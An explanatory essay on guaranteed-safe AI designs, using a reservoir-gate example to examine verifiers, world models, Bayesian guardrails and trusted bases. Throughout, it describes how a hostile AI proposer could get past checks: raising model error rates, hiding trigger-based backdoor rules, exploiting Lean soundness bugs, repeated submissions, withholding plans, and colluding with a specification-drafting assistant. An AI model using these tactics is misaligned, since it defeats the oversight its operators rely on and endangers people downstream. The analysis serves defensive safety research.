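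Tests do have one advantage over proofs, because a tester may notice problems that the specification leaves out. For example, someone watching a simulated reservoir may see that the river below the dam has run dry, even though the specification doesn't mention the river.

### What refusals cost

Some false rejections come from the form of certificate that the verifier understands. Suppose it accepts only intervals, and a proposer submits the following release rule:

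- at 5 metres or above, release 2 metres;
- between 4 and 5 metres, release 4 metres;
- at 4 metres or below, release whatever stands above 3 metres.

Starting from 5 metres, the level drops to between 3 and 4 in the first hour and stays in that range after that, so the rule is safe in the model. But any interval that contains both 3 and 5 also contains 4.5, and from there the rule could lower the level to 0.5 metres. No interval can therefore certify this rule, although a verifier that accepted a range plus a single point could easily pass it.

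(A practical operator might be glad to see the rule refused, since one mistake about the starting level could set off the dangerous release. The verifier refuses it for want of a certificate, however, and would refuse a perfectly sensible rule for the same reason.)

A richer language of certificates reduces these losses. ARIA's first thesis lists several kinds of certificate already in use, including barrier certificates, which prove that the system can never cross a given boundary. The programme set out to combine as many kinds as possible in one language, so that an AI system could use any valid argument it found.

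No language can remove false rejections altogether if plans may be arbitrary computer programs. Imagine a program that carries out some long computation and floods the valley if the computation ever finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs for ever. If every safe program had an acceptable certificate, one could find out whether any computation finishes by running it and searching for a certificate at the same time, since one or the other must eventually succeed. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method for this exists. So a sound verifier must refuse some safe programs whatever certificates come with them. (Turing's result concerns computers with unlimited memory. On a real machine a proof always exists in principle, but it may be far too long to use.)

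A cautious world model can rule out plans that would in fact be safe. In the reservoir example, the model allows for an inflow of up to 1 metre, so an accepted rule can never leave more than 9 metres in the reservoir after a release. If the river never actually brings more than 0.6 metres, the operator could safely leave 9.4. The operator therefore loses 0.4 metres of storage, or 5% of the permitted range.

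For controllers of real systems, the proposals offer goals more than measured results. ARIA originally aimed to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller that had verified safety bounds and still beat uncertified ones on both performance and resilience, but the programme's thesis contains no such result. Its broader argument doesn't depend on certified systems performing nearly that well. Dalrymple thought international cooperation on such designs could become rational if they delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way, which suggests he was willing to consider giving up most of that value.

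Proofs have also taken a lot of labour. Tegmark and Omohundro mention the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, for which people wrote both the code and a proof of its properties "with gargantuan effort". They expect AI to take over this work. Dalrymple and colleagues add that much of the work needs to be done only once. A company has to repeat thorough tests for each new AI system, whereas it could reuse a good specification and verification method.

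### When the proposer won't cooperate

Ammann concedes that an uncooperative proposer can waste the operator's time and reduce performance. The operator would also find it hard to tell such a proposer from an incompetent one. In the divisor experiment, the model gave a correct answer with a worthless certificate because it had failed to learn the method, but a model that was holding back would have produced the same output.

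Because the check is sound, its verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the plan. The operator can therefore ask several AI systems and human engineers for plans, and accept a proof from any of them. One cooperative proposer is enough to supply a good plan, and adding a hostile one creates no new way for a plan to break the specification.

If no useful plan passes for a long time, the people in charge may still come under pressure and loosen the specification or make exceptions. The theorem would hold for the loosened specification, but it would guarantee less.

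davidad has a reply to the worry that proofs may never come. A commenter doubted that model checking could work even in principle on a world model as large as his plan requires, because any simplification small enough to check would lose precision. davidad answered that a checker can reach valid bounds in finite time even for a model with infinitely many states. The bounds may be too loose to justify using the policy, but then the policy never leaves the box, and the project has flopped without causing a catastrophe. He agreed that existing methods probably wouldn't scale well.

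This is a good answer when nobody urgently needs a policy. At the reservoir, whether it is good enough depends on what happens to the gate while the operator waits for an acceptable rule. If the gate stays shut, water at 5 metres could rise past the limit in the sixth hour, so a hostile proposer could cause a flood by submitting nothing.

The backup policy therefore needs its own certificate in advance, covering every state in which it might take over. The simple rule with its threshold at 6 metres can serve as the backup, but the interval from 4 to 8 doesn't prove this, because an earlier plan might have left the level at 9. The whole range from 2 to 10 works as a certificate instead, because under the same rule a level below 6 leads to one between 2 and 7, and a level of 6 or above leads to one between 5 and 10. The rule can thus take over from any permitted level and keep the reservoir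 within its limits indefinitely, however long the proposer refuses to cooperate.

Some uses have no fallback this good. Dalrymple hoped that guaranteed-safe systems would eventually help defend humanity against rogue AIs. If a proposer withheld the plans for such a defence, the checks might still block every unsafe plan, but people would remain in danger from rogue AIs.

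## Does the guarantee hold when the world model is wrong or the verifier only estimates?

A proof that a release rule is safe is a proof about the reservoir's equations, and the real reservoir may not follow them. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much confidence remains. Suppose a verifier has proved that a policy meets its specification for $n$ steps in the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

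$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $n$ is 100, the bound is $0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$. At the reservoir, 100 hourly steps last about four days. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the same error rate gives a bound of less than 0.02%. A 99% bound over a year requires the model to be wrong in no more than about one hour in 870,000.

The formula is cautious, because it counts every error in the model as a failure. An hour with 1.1 metres of inflow contradicts the model but does no damage if the level is 5 metres. (Strictly, $\varepsilon$ must limit the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened yet. If it limits only the overall chance at each step, the bound is $1 - n\varepsilon$, or 0.9 in the example.)

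### How a proposer can raise the error rate

An operator would probably estimate $\varepsilon$ by comparing the model with past records. Suppose the model assumes the gauge is accurate, but the records show that silt caused it to misread for one hour in every 1,000. A release of 3 metres or more stirs up silt from the bed and has an even chance of fouling the gauge for an hour, but under the rules used so far, such a release happened only once in 500 hours.

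A hostile proposer that knows about the silt could submit a rule that releases nothing when the water is below 8 metres and releases 4 metres when it is at 8 or above. The interval from 4 to 9 metres is a valid certificate, so a sound verifier accepts the rule. If the river adds a steady half metre an hour, the rule makes twelve large releases in the first 100 hours. The chance that the gauge stays clean throughout is $(1/2)^{12}$, or about one in 4,000. Using the historical error rate, the operator would have put the chance that the model holds at 90.5% or more.

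The formula is still correct, but $\varepsilon$ has to hold for the policy that the operator actually puts into operation. Write $\varepsilon_\pi$ for the highest chance of a model error at any step under policy $\pi$, and $A$ for the accepted set. Since the proposer picks the policy, the operator needs

$$\varepsilon_\pi \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \pi \in A.$$

Past records can't establish this, because they cover only the policies that people happened to use.

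A proposer with no ill intent could arrive at the same rule. If the dam's turbines work best at high flow, a proposer that optimises for electricity might favour large, infrequent releases and foul the gauge by accident. A hostile proposer would look for such errors deliberately and prefer the ones that lead to a flood.

### Verifiers that only estimate

The discussion so far has assumed that the verifier is sound and only the world model is wrong. Many useful problems may be too hard for a sound verifier, so designers also consider verifiers that estimate the probability of harm. Such verifiers fall mostly in the middle of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

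| Level | What the verifier does | What the operator has when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Samples cases in a way that would eventually cover all of them | An estimate that would be right after unlimited computation |
| 7 | Also looks first where failures seem most likely | The same, after a more determined search for failures |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has not yet covered | An estimate with a known margin of error |
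| 9 | Computes a bound that the true probability cannot exceed | A sound bound, which may be zero |

A rule might let the reservoir overflow only after twenty consecutive hours, each with more than 0.9 metres of inflow. A Level 6 verifier might draw each hour's inflow uniformly from 0 to 1 metre. The chance that inflow exceeds 0.9 metres in every hour of a particular twenty-hour period is $10^{-20}$, so the verifier would report no danger for as long as anyone was willing to run it. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls this the problem of "missing modes". More computation makes the estimate more trustworthy, but the operator can't rely on it at any given moment.

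A Level 7 verifier could search for the worst inflow instead of relying on chance to find it, and would probably try twenty wet hours early. ARIA made this kind of search a condition for accepting weaker guarantees. In the first version of its original thesis, in February 2024, it asked for sound bounds. In a revision, it also accepted estimates that are correct only in the limit, provided that they "incorporate adversarial training". One method it lists there combines a Level 6 estimator with an adversarial search over everything the model leaves open, which at the reservoir means the inflow.

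This condition probably exists because random sampling misses rare failures, and a hostile proposer would look for a plan whose failures rarely appear in the samples. Adversarial search removes some of that advantage but doesn't produce a bound. Dalrymple and colleagues require Level 8 or above for a strong guarantee, so ARIA was willing to fund something weaker.

A failed search should reassure an operator less if the proposer is better at searching than the verifier, and the proposer starts with an advantage because it wrote the plan. For example, a release rule could open the gate fully whenever the last twelve readings match a secret sequence. An automated search would be unlikely to find that sequence. The river would also be unlikely to produce it, so the proposer would need an accomplice to tamper with the readings. A Level 9 verifier would reject the rule without having to guess the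 sequence, as long as some permitted inflows could produce it.

### Many attempts at an imperfect check

A hostile proposer benefits from repeated attempts, as a dishonest prover does in an interactive proof. If a verifier wrongly accepts each bad plan with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others, a proposer that submits 10,000 bad plans has about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. To keep this probability below 1%, the operator would have to stop the proposer after 100 bad plans. This limit would also hurt an honest proposer, which may need many attempts to find a plan the verifier can certify.

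The error rate is also a poor guide to what share of accepted plans are bad. Suppose 1% of an honest proposer's plans are bad and the verifier accepts half of the good ones. Then about two in a million accepted plans are bad. If a hostile proposer submits only bad plans to the same verifier, every accepted plan is bad.

Errors are rarely independent. In one extreme case, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the verifier has a defect that makes it accept every bad plan, and otherwise it accepts none. The proposer's chance of getting a bad plan accepted is then 1 in 10,000 however often it tries, but if the defect exists, every attempt succeeds.

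The problem is worse if the verifier always misjudges the same plans and those plans share a feature. For example, it might underestimate the danger of any rule that makes many small adjustments. The proposer needs only one success to find the pattern, and can then produce any number of variations. With its own copy of the verifier, it could do all this in private and submit a bad plan that passes on the first attempt. In that case, neither a low average error rate nor a limit on submissions gives any protection.

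Training can teach a proposer these patterns even if nobody intends it. ARIA's original thesis suggests using the verifier during training, so that the policy never tries an action the verifier would reject, and feeding counterexamples back into the training data. This is harmless and saves time if the verifier is sound, but if it only estimates, training may favour policies whose faults it misses.

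### A guarantee for every model in a set

The proposed remedy for errors in the world model is to require safety in a whole set of models $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}: \quad \psi(\pi, m) = 1.$$

If one of these models describes the real world correctly, the policy is safe there. The operator no longer has to rely on an error rate that the proposer could raise.

The reservoir's modellers could stop the attack, even if they knew nothing about silt, by allowing the gauge to be wrong by up to 2 metres in any hour, without specifying why or how often. The hostile rule, with its threshold at 8 metres, would then fail, because a true level of 9.5 metres could read as 7.5, in which case the gate would stay shut and the level could rise to 10.5. The earlier rule, which releases 1 metre at readings of 6 or above, would still pass. It keeps the gate shut only when the true level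 is below 8 and releases water only when the true level is at least 4, so the level stays between 3 and 9.

The commenter on davidad's post hoped that some model in the set, or some mixture of models, would expose any hostile plan. The set must be wide enough to do that but narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. The commenter thought there should be a small example of this working, and reported that davidad agreed and had it on his list of things to demonstrate.

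The argument fails if no model in the set contains the mechanism that does the harm. Lowering a reservoir quickly can make a waterlogged earth bank slip. Suppose such a slip would breach the dam, and the plan is to release nothing when the gauge reads below 7 metres, and 3 metres of water when it reads 7 or above. In every model, this rule keeps the level between 2 and 10 metres, even if the gauge is wrong by 2 metres. In reality, the 3-metre release makes the bank slip and the reservoir drains. The specification forbids a level below 2 metres, but the bank holds in every model, so this failure has zero probability in each of them. Mixing the models makes no difference, because any weighted average of those probabilities is also zero.

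The modellers could allow for unknown mechanisms by adding an unexplained loss of water to the equation. But even a loss of 1 centimetre an hour, with no inflow, would take the level from 5 metres to 2 in 300 hours and then below the limit. The verifier would have to reject every rule, including one that never opens the gate. To keep the set useful, the modellers have to say roughly when large losses can and can't happen, which requires some idea of the mechanism. Knightian uncertainty is therefore a good way to handle a known quantity whose size is uncertain, but it doesn't help modellers decide which quantities to include.

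A proposer can exploit a missing mechanism on purpose only if it knows about that mechanism. In davidad's plan, the planning system would learn only from the world model, so it couldn't aim at a mechanism that the model lacked, though it might still trigger one by accident. He also suspected that an AI could rarely work out that real physics differs from the best available theory. That may be true of fundamental physics, but it is less reassuring about earth banks, whose behaviour engineers understand well but a modeller might forget to include. ARIA now expects most proposers to be frontier models from other organisations, and their training data probably cover how earth banks behave.

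### Learning which theories to fear

A designer could start with a very large list of theories and let data narrow it down, instead of choosing a set of models by hand. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove bounds on harm for a guardrail that works this way. They compare it to a committee whose members all hold different theories that fit the data. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which, so a majority vote could go wrong. However, the true probability of harm can't be higher than the highest figure any member gives.

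Members with far-fetched theories would block everything, so the guardrail also considers how plausible each theory is. Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior probability $P(\tau)$, and the data $D$ turn this into a posterior probability $P(\tau \mid D)$. Write $H=1$ for harm, $x$ for the proposed action and its context, and $\tau^*$ for the true theory. The simplest guardrail uses the theory that maximises

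$$P(\tau \mid D)\; P(H=1 \mid x, \tau, D).$$

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, the probability of harm under this theory is at least as high as the true probability. They assume that the list of theories is countable, that no two theories are the same, and that the true one is on the list with a prior above zero. They also assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, an assumption they call unrealistic. The theorem includes no estimate of how much data is enough, so an operator couldn't tell when the bound had begun to hold.

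Their other main result drops the independence assumption and needs no waiting period. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability, and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the running total down to and including that theory. Here is an example with four theories and $\alpha = 0.05$:

| Theory | Posterior | Posterior ÷ running total | Kept? | Probability of harm |
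|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | Yes | 2% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 40% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | No | 90% |

The posterior-weighted average over all four theories is about 6%. The cautious guardrail uses the highest figure among the theories it keeps, 40%. If the operator refuses anything above 10%, averaging would allow this action and the cautious guardrail would block it.

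If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest probability of harm under any of the retained theories is at least the true probability of harm, at all times and for all proposed actions simultaneously. The bound therefore holds even if a hostile proposer studies the guardrail before choosing an action, as long as the guardrail calculates the posteriors exactly.

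The condition on $\alpha$ is hard to meet because the prior probability of the true theory is unknown and may be tiny. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each of ten features was either present or absent in each arm, and an arm's average payout depended on which of its features were on a hidden list. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. The agent could play up to 25 times and favoured arms that seemed to pay well, but a payout above a certain size made the machine explode. A bound that holds with 95% probability would require $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005.

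Over 10,000 episodes, guardrails with $\alpha$ close to 0 blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Those with $\alpha$ close to 1 seldom blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like simple averaging. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per play, since 25 plays at that risk carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

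With large values of $\alpha$, the guardrail's estimates were at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guaranteed. But when an action's true chance of harm was 50%, the estimates were usually too low. They did well overall because of the less dangerous actions, whereas a hostile proposer would choose the dangerous ones. The agent in this part of the experiment picked actions at random, so the results don't show how much less reliable the estimates would be with a hostile agent.

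In practice a neural network would have to approximate the posteriors, and the theorems don't cover its errors. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask how to make sure the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A plan proposer could therefore search for loopholes in an approximate guardrail, as it could with any other imperfect verifier.

The guardrail offers a partial defence against a proposer that tampers with the record of harm. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another when the sensors record it. While the sensors work, their predictions are identical, so no amount of data favours either theory. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail very probably keeps both. If tampering is also harmful under the theory about real harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

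None of this helps if the true theory isn't on the list. With independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. If nobody has ever lowered a reservoir quickly, the closest theory might fit every reading from it and still leave out the possibility that a bank slips.

### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

Critics doubt that people can write down a set of models that includes the real world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, and that nobody can yet turn the relevant parts of the world into such a system. In his example, engineers formally verified that the Perseverance rover's landing software would not fail through internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth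 of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

Biology is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a verifier could bound the risk that a DNA sequence has harmful uses. Dickson thinks doing this precisely, even for viruses alone, would require simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The modellers would also need detailed data on the body's initial state, and scientists at Google took several years to map a millionth of a human brain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

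Some of this criticism addresses stronger claims than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Dickson says supporters mostly hope to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that a specification may allow some probability of harm. Another reader objected that Dickson had picked the hardest version of the DNA problem. The 2024 paper also proposes synthesisers that provably can't make particular pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body, though such a specification wouldn't cover unlisted pathogens.

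Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection and gave three replies. One is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This works for uncertainty the modellers know about, but not for something they forgot to include, such as the earth bank.

They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But this shows only that the AI could have such a model. People need one they can read and audit, and the design must guard against a hostile proposer whose model is better than the verifier's.

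Finally, they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers testing, but it doesn't show that the guarantee will be strong.

Ammann mainly replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that only predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. If the model allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps more, its guarantees also hold in the real world. It doesn't need complete data on initial conditions either, since it can cover a range of them. She mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs,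 which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players.

Ammann notes that the springs had no certified error bound. The robot is good evidence that rough models can support skilled behaviour, but weaker evidence about hostile proposers, because nobody was looking for strokes for which the springs are inaccurate. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible. In the comments on her post, Ammann was also asked how anyone could build one for human psychology.

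The disagreement is partly about how much AI will help. Dickson accepts that AI will speed up proofs, but saw little sign that it would soon help with modelling, which he thinks is the real difficulty. Ammann expects AI to extend formal models to increasingly complex physical systems, and says reasonable people can disagree about how soon.

She also relies on two protections outside the model, a monitor and a backup controller. In the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier only has to confirm, a couple of steps at a time, that the backup could still recover, rather than prove that the main controller will be safe for ever. The reservoir's backup rule can take over from any level between 2 and 10 metres, so the verifier could check each hour that the next release keeps the level in that range.

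This makes the proof much easier and lets new measurements correct the model during operation. It works well for slow errors, such as a gauge that drifts over several days. But if a 3-metre release makes the bank slip, the monitor raises the alarm when the water is already leaving, and the backup rule can only close the gate.

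## What must still be trusted once the proposer is not?

The trusted base of a guaranteed-safe design is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold in the world. The soundness theorem keeps the proposer's honesty out of it, but a good deal remains. At the reservoir, the operator still depends on all of these:

| Part | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid certificates | A bug makes it accept an interval that the water can leave |
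| Translation | The gate's computer runs the rule that the proof is about | Two programs read the same file differently |
| Software and hardware | They carry out the rule as written | The computer crashes in a storm, or the gate jams |
| World model | It covers everything the river and dam might do | An hour brings 1.3 metres of inflow |
| Specification | Every plan that satisfies it is acceptable | It doesn't mention the river below the dam |
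| Barriers around the proposer | It affects the world only through accepted plans | Its submission contains code that tampers with the checker |

A fault in any of these parts is more dangerous if the proposer is hostile, because a hostile proposer will look for it.

### From the proof to the gate

A proof is about a mathematical object, and somebody has to make sure the gate's computer runs the same thing. Suppose a proposer's file sets a rule's threshold at "6.000" metres. The verifier reads this as six. The gate's computer uses the full stop to separate thousands, so it reads six thousand and never opens the gate. The reservoir can then overflow even though the proof is valid. An honest proposer might write "6.000" by chance, but a hostile one that had studied both programs would do it on purpose.

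ARIA's first thesis proposed software that would package a verified neural network for use, with high assurance that the package computes exactly the function in the proof. This was only a "stretch goal". The second thesis treats a related problem as a research question, because anyone who receives a proof from another organisation needs good reason to believe that the proof applies to the system they are about to use.

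Differential privacy protects people in a dataset by adding random noise to published statistics. Lean (2026), in a presentation on verified software, mentions an attack that broke it by exploiting the way computers round numbers. SampCert, a verified program for generating the noise, has more than 12,000 lines of proof. Its developers built their own tool to extract the working program from the verified one, so they have to trust that tool instead of the Lean compiler.

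Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which must stay consistent even if messages get lost. The team read the code, simulated network and disk failures, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The team found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, despite searching for more than eight months.

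Nine of the eleven shim bugs made a server crash or hang. One server, for example, crashed when it received only part of a client request, because it assumed that each request would arrive in one piece. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but they show a fairly clear pattern in which the proofs held and the failures came from a few hundred lines of code around them.

Tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, had a similar result. In a project published in 2011, testers ran randomly generated programs through eleven compilers for three years and reported 325 bugs. They found six wrong translations in CompCert, all caused by parts of the compiler that the proof didn't cover. Two more bugs came from the proof's description of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number. Another program, the assembler, rejected the oversized numbers before they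 could cause harm. CompCert's main developer then extended the verified part, and six processor-years of testing found no wrong translations in the new version.

Later tests ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions of CompCert and found no errors. But the ordinary compiler GCC made only one error in the first run and none in the second, so by then random testing barely distinguished the two compilers. CompCert's proof also covers programs that a hostile author might write but a random generator would not.

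A more recent case is a verified implementation of zlib, a data compression library. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes trying to break it with huge numbers of unusual inputs. According to the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026) under the same title, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. The two bugs found were outside the proofs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in Lean's runtime, which the verified program runs on.

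There is good evidence that verified components can also withstand human attackers. ARIA's second thesis cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which red teams attacked real machines, including a manned helicopter. The verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood the attacks.

### Faults in proof checkers

A proof checker can be very simple. Omohundro's example is Metamath, a proof system whose proofs can be checked by a 350-line Python program. The program checks about 40,000 theorems in a few seconds, and only those 350 lines have to be correct. Proof assistants such as Lean do much more, and their users see the proof-checking kernel's result only through other software, which can also be wrong.

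Fonseca and colleagues found two faults in IronFleet, one of the three systems they studied, that together let any program pass verification, including one that asserted a falsehood. The build tool read the verifier's summary but missed a further message that the prover, which did the reasoning, had crashed. IronFleet also came with incompatible library files that made the prover crash. Neither fault was in the code that reasons about proofs. Fonseca and colleagues note that the correctness of such tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary.

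AI provers have already benefited from faults of this kind. In spring 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs. A user of the Lean Zulip forum traced three of its wrong solutions to a fault in how Lean reported errors. Lean showed no error even though it hadn't added the theorem to its store of proved results. The kernel therefore hadn't accepted anything false, and DeepSeek could have caught the problem by checking that each theorem was in the store.

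A participant on Lean Zulip (2025) called on DeepSeek to recheck all its proofs, report any change in its scores and have outsiders verify its results on PutnamBench, a set of competition problems. He expected the score on another benchmark, miniF2F, to fall by only one solution. The PutnamBench solutions weren't yet public, so nobody outside DeepSeek could tell how many were affected. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, who took the forum discussion to suggest that those proofs were "nonsense".

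The faults found in 2026 were more serious, because several were in the kernel itself. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is processing it. Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found that a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could make it accept any theorem. According to the July release notes from Lean (2026), such programs already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. If an operator opens a hostile proposer's file in Lean, the proposer's code therefore runs before the kernel has checked anything.

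Lean's developers therefore recommend a separate tool, comparator, for proofs whose authors may be dishonest. It exports the proof as data, and a kernel checks it where the submission's code can't interfere. Hulin's bug didn't affect comparator, which also confirms that the theorem proved is the one requested and so would have caught DeepSeek-Prover-V2's missing theorems.

A few days later, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. It relied on another bug, an error in how the kernel handled one kind of data type. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying that they received a report on 28 July and pushed a fix one hour later.

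The August release notes from Lean (2026) listed five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five affected comparator unless users also ran an external checker such as Nanoda, a separate implementation of Lean's rules. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Nanoda had also accepted the false Collatz proof. A second checker is worth having only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. The same article mentions that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

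A fault in a low-level library function outside the kernel emerged in September. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used it to make Lean display a tiny proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and a pre-release of the next version contains the patch. Shortly before, Anthropic had announced a genuine formalisation of the same theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody can read a proof that long, so everyone must rely on the checker.

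Kumar knew that his proof was false and used it to publicise his company. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed the proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see that it was a cheat. The article also describes a disagreement over whether a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year. In December 2025, a participant on Lean Zulip (2025) said that AI proofs exploiting Lean's quirks had been "rare so far".

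But in 2026 the finders of these bugs reported or published them, which a hostile proposer wouldn't do. If GPT-5.6 Sol can help a researcher find a hole in the kernel, an AI of similar ability could presumably find one and save it for later. The operator can limit the damage by storing every certificate and rechecking it after each repair, which would eventually expose a false one. By then, though, the plan might have been controlling the gate for months.

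### What the proposer can do before the check

Even a perfect checker controls only what happens to submitted plans. If the proposer searches for plans on a computer connected to the internet, it can cause harm without submitting anything. It might also write a persuasive explanation that leads the operator's staff to skip a step.

davidad's architecture restricts the second route. From a superintelligent proposer, it would accept only arguments that a particular policy, combined with the world model, satisfies the specification. "There is nothing normative in such an argument", he wrote, so the proposer has no occasion to tell people what they ought to want. He conceded that the policy itself might try to persuade people once it was running, if someone had built a detailed model of how humans respond to language. He counted this as deliberate misuse, because his plan calls for a world model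 that is largely agnostic about human behaviour.

### Who writes the specification and the world model?

When Omohundro argued online that his approach doesn't depend on trustworthy AI, a commenter accepted this for any specification that a proof checker can understand, but added, "Where I expect to need an AI is for generating the right specifications." If that is right, the design would still have to trust an AI to generate the specifications before the check, even though it is meant to keep AI out of the trusted base.

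Omohundro expected the first specifications to be computer-checkable versions of existing rules, such as the US health authorities' rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Another participant described a NASA project in which experts filled in a standard template with safety requirements for a spacecraft, and researchers then devised a logic that could express them. This seems a good way to start where such rules exist, but the laboratory rules are meant for human staff, who use common sense to handle whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that the rules would need extending as AI becomes more powerful, and the commenter's point applies to those extensions.

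In its first thesis, ARIA planned to fine-tune "(near-)human-level" AI systems to turn experts' language into formal statements, extract data from spreadsheets and technical drawings, and derive mathematical models from scientific papers. The systems would also suggest corrections to data that looked inconsistent. People would supervise this work and audit the finished models, which the thesis calls the "root of trust".

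Correcting data can weaken the guarantee a proof provides. Suppose the river's records contain three hours with 1.3 metres of inflow each, and the assistant recommends deleting them as instrument errors. The remaining data support the model's range of 0 to 1 metre. A proposer can then submit a rule that always releases all water above 9 metres and nothing else. The verifier accepts it because the level never passes 10 metres in the model. But the next time 1.3 metres flows in during an hour, a full reservoir will reach 10.3 metres.

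An honest drafting assistant could make the same mistake, but an honest proposer would have no reason to exploit it. If both are hostile, the assistant can create the mistake for the proposer to exploit, perhaps without the two communicating. Under the first thesis, ARIA would have fine-tuned copies of a frontier model for different jobs, so any bad aims in the original model could have survived in both the assistant and the proposer.

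davidad's answer to concerns about value judgements is to settle them early. The arguments about what people should want take place before or during the drafting of the specification, and people should draft it with the help of AI assistants that are "not smarter-than-human". The more capable AI enters only afterwards, when the question is purely whether a policy satisfies the text.

Current systems make that condition hard to apply. ARIA writes in its second thesis that AI can already code "at superhuman levels in narrow settings". Its example is Claude Opus 4.6, which reproduced a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. A formal specification is much like code, so an assistant may be better than its auditors at drafting one, even if it knows less than they do about rivers.

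An operator could meet davidad's condition by drafting with an older, weaker model. But then a weaker system and its human supervisors would have to foresee every gap that a stronger proposer might find. The weaker model also wouldn't need superhuman ability to leave a gap that experts overlook, since human experts leave such gaps by accident. davidad's separation of stages doesn't make the assistant's draft trustworthy, but it is still useful because it keeps the most capable system away from the value judgements.

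### Checking that a specification says what people meant

IronFleet's specification shows how easily experts can miss a gap. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and a server should still carry out the request only once. IronFleet's software did this, but its specification didn't require it. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this property, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues admit that the omission wasn't obvious to them at first.

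Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, explains why this problem is harder than checking code. Code can be compared with a specification, but a specification can only be compared with what the user wants, which exists only in the user's head. In one of his examples, a program must find the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the shared elements.

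An automated test exposed this gap. It starts from an example with a known right answer, such as the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, whose shared elements are 2 and 3. The test then alters the answer and checks whether the specification rejects the altered version. A specification that accepts an empty list here is incomplete. Across a larger set of specifications, the same method found three that the experts had labelled wrongly and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

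The reservoir's operator could run a similar test on the record of a day that everyone considers acceptable. The specification rejects the record if someone changes one of the levels to 11 metres. But if they change the releases so that the gate discharges 4 metres in one hour and then stays shut for four, the level can remain in range, and the specification accepts the record. The operator would learn that the specification doesn't limit sudden releases.

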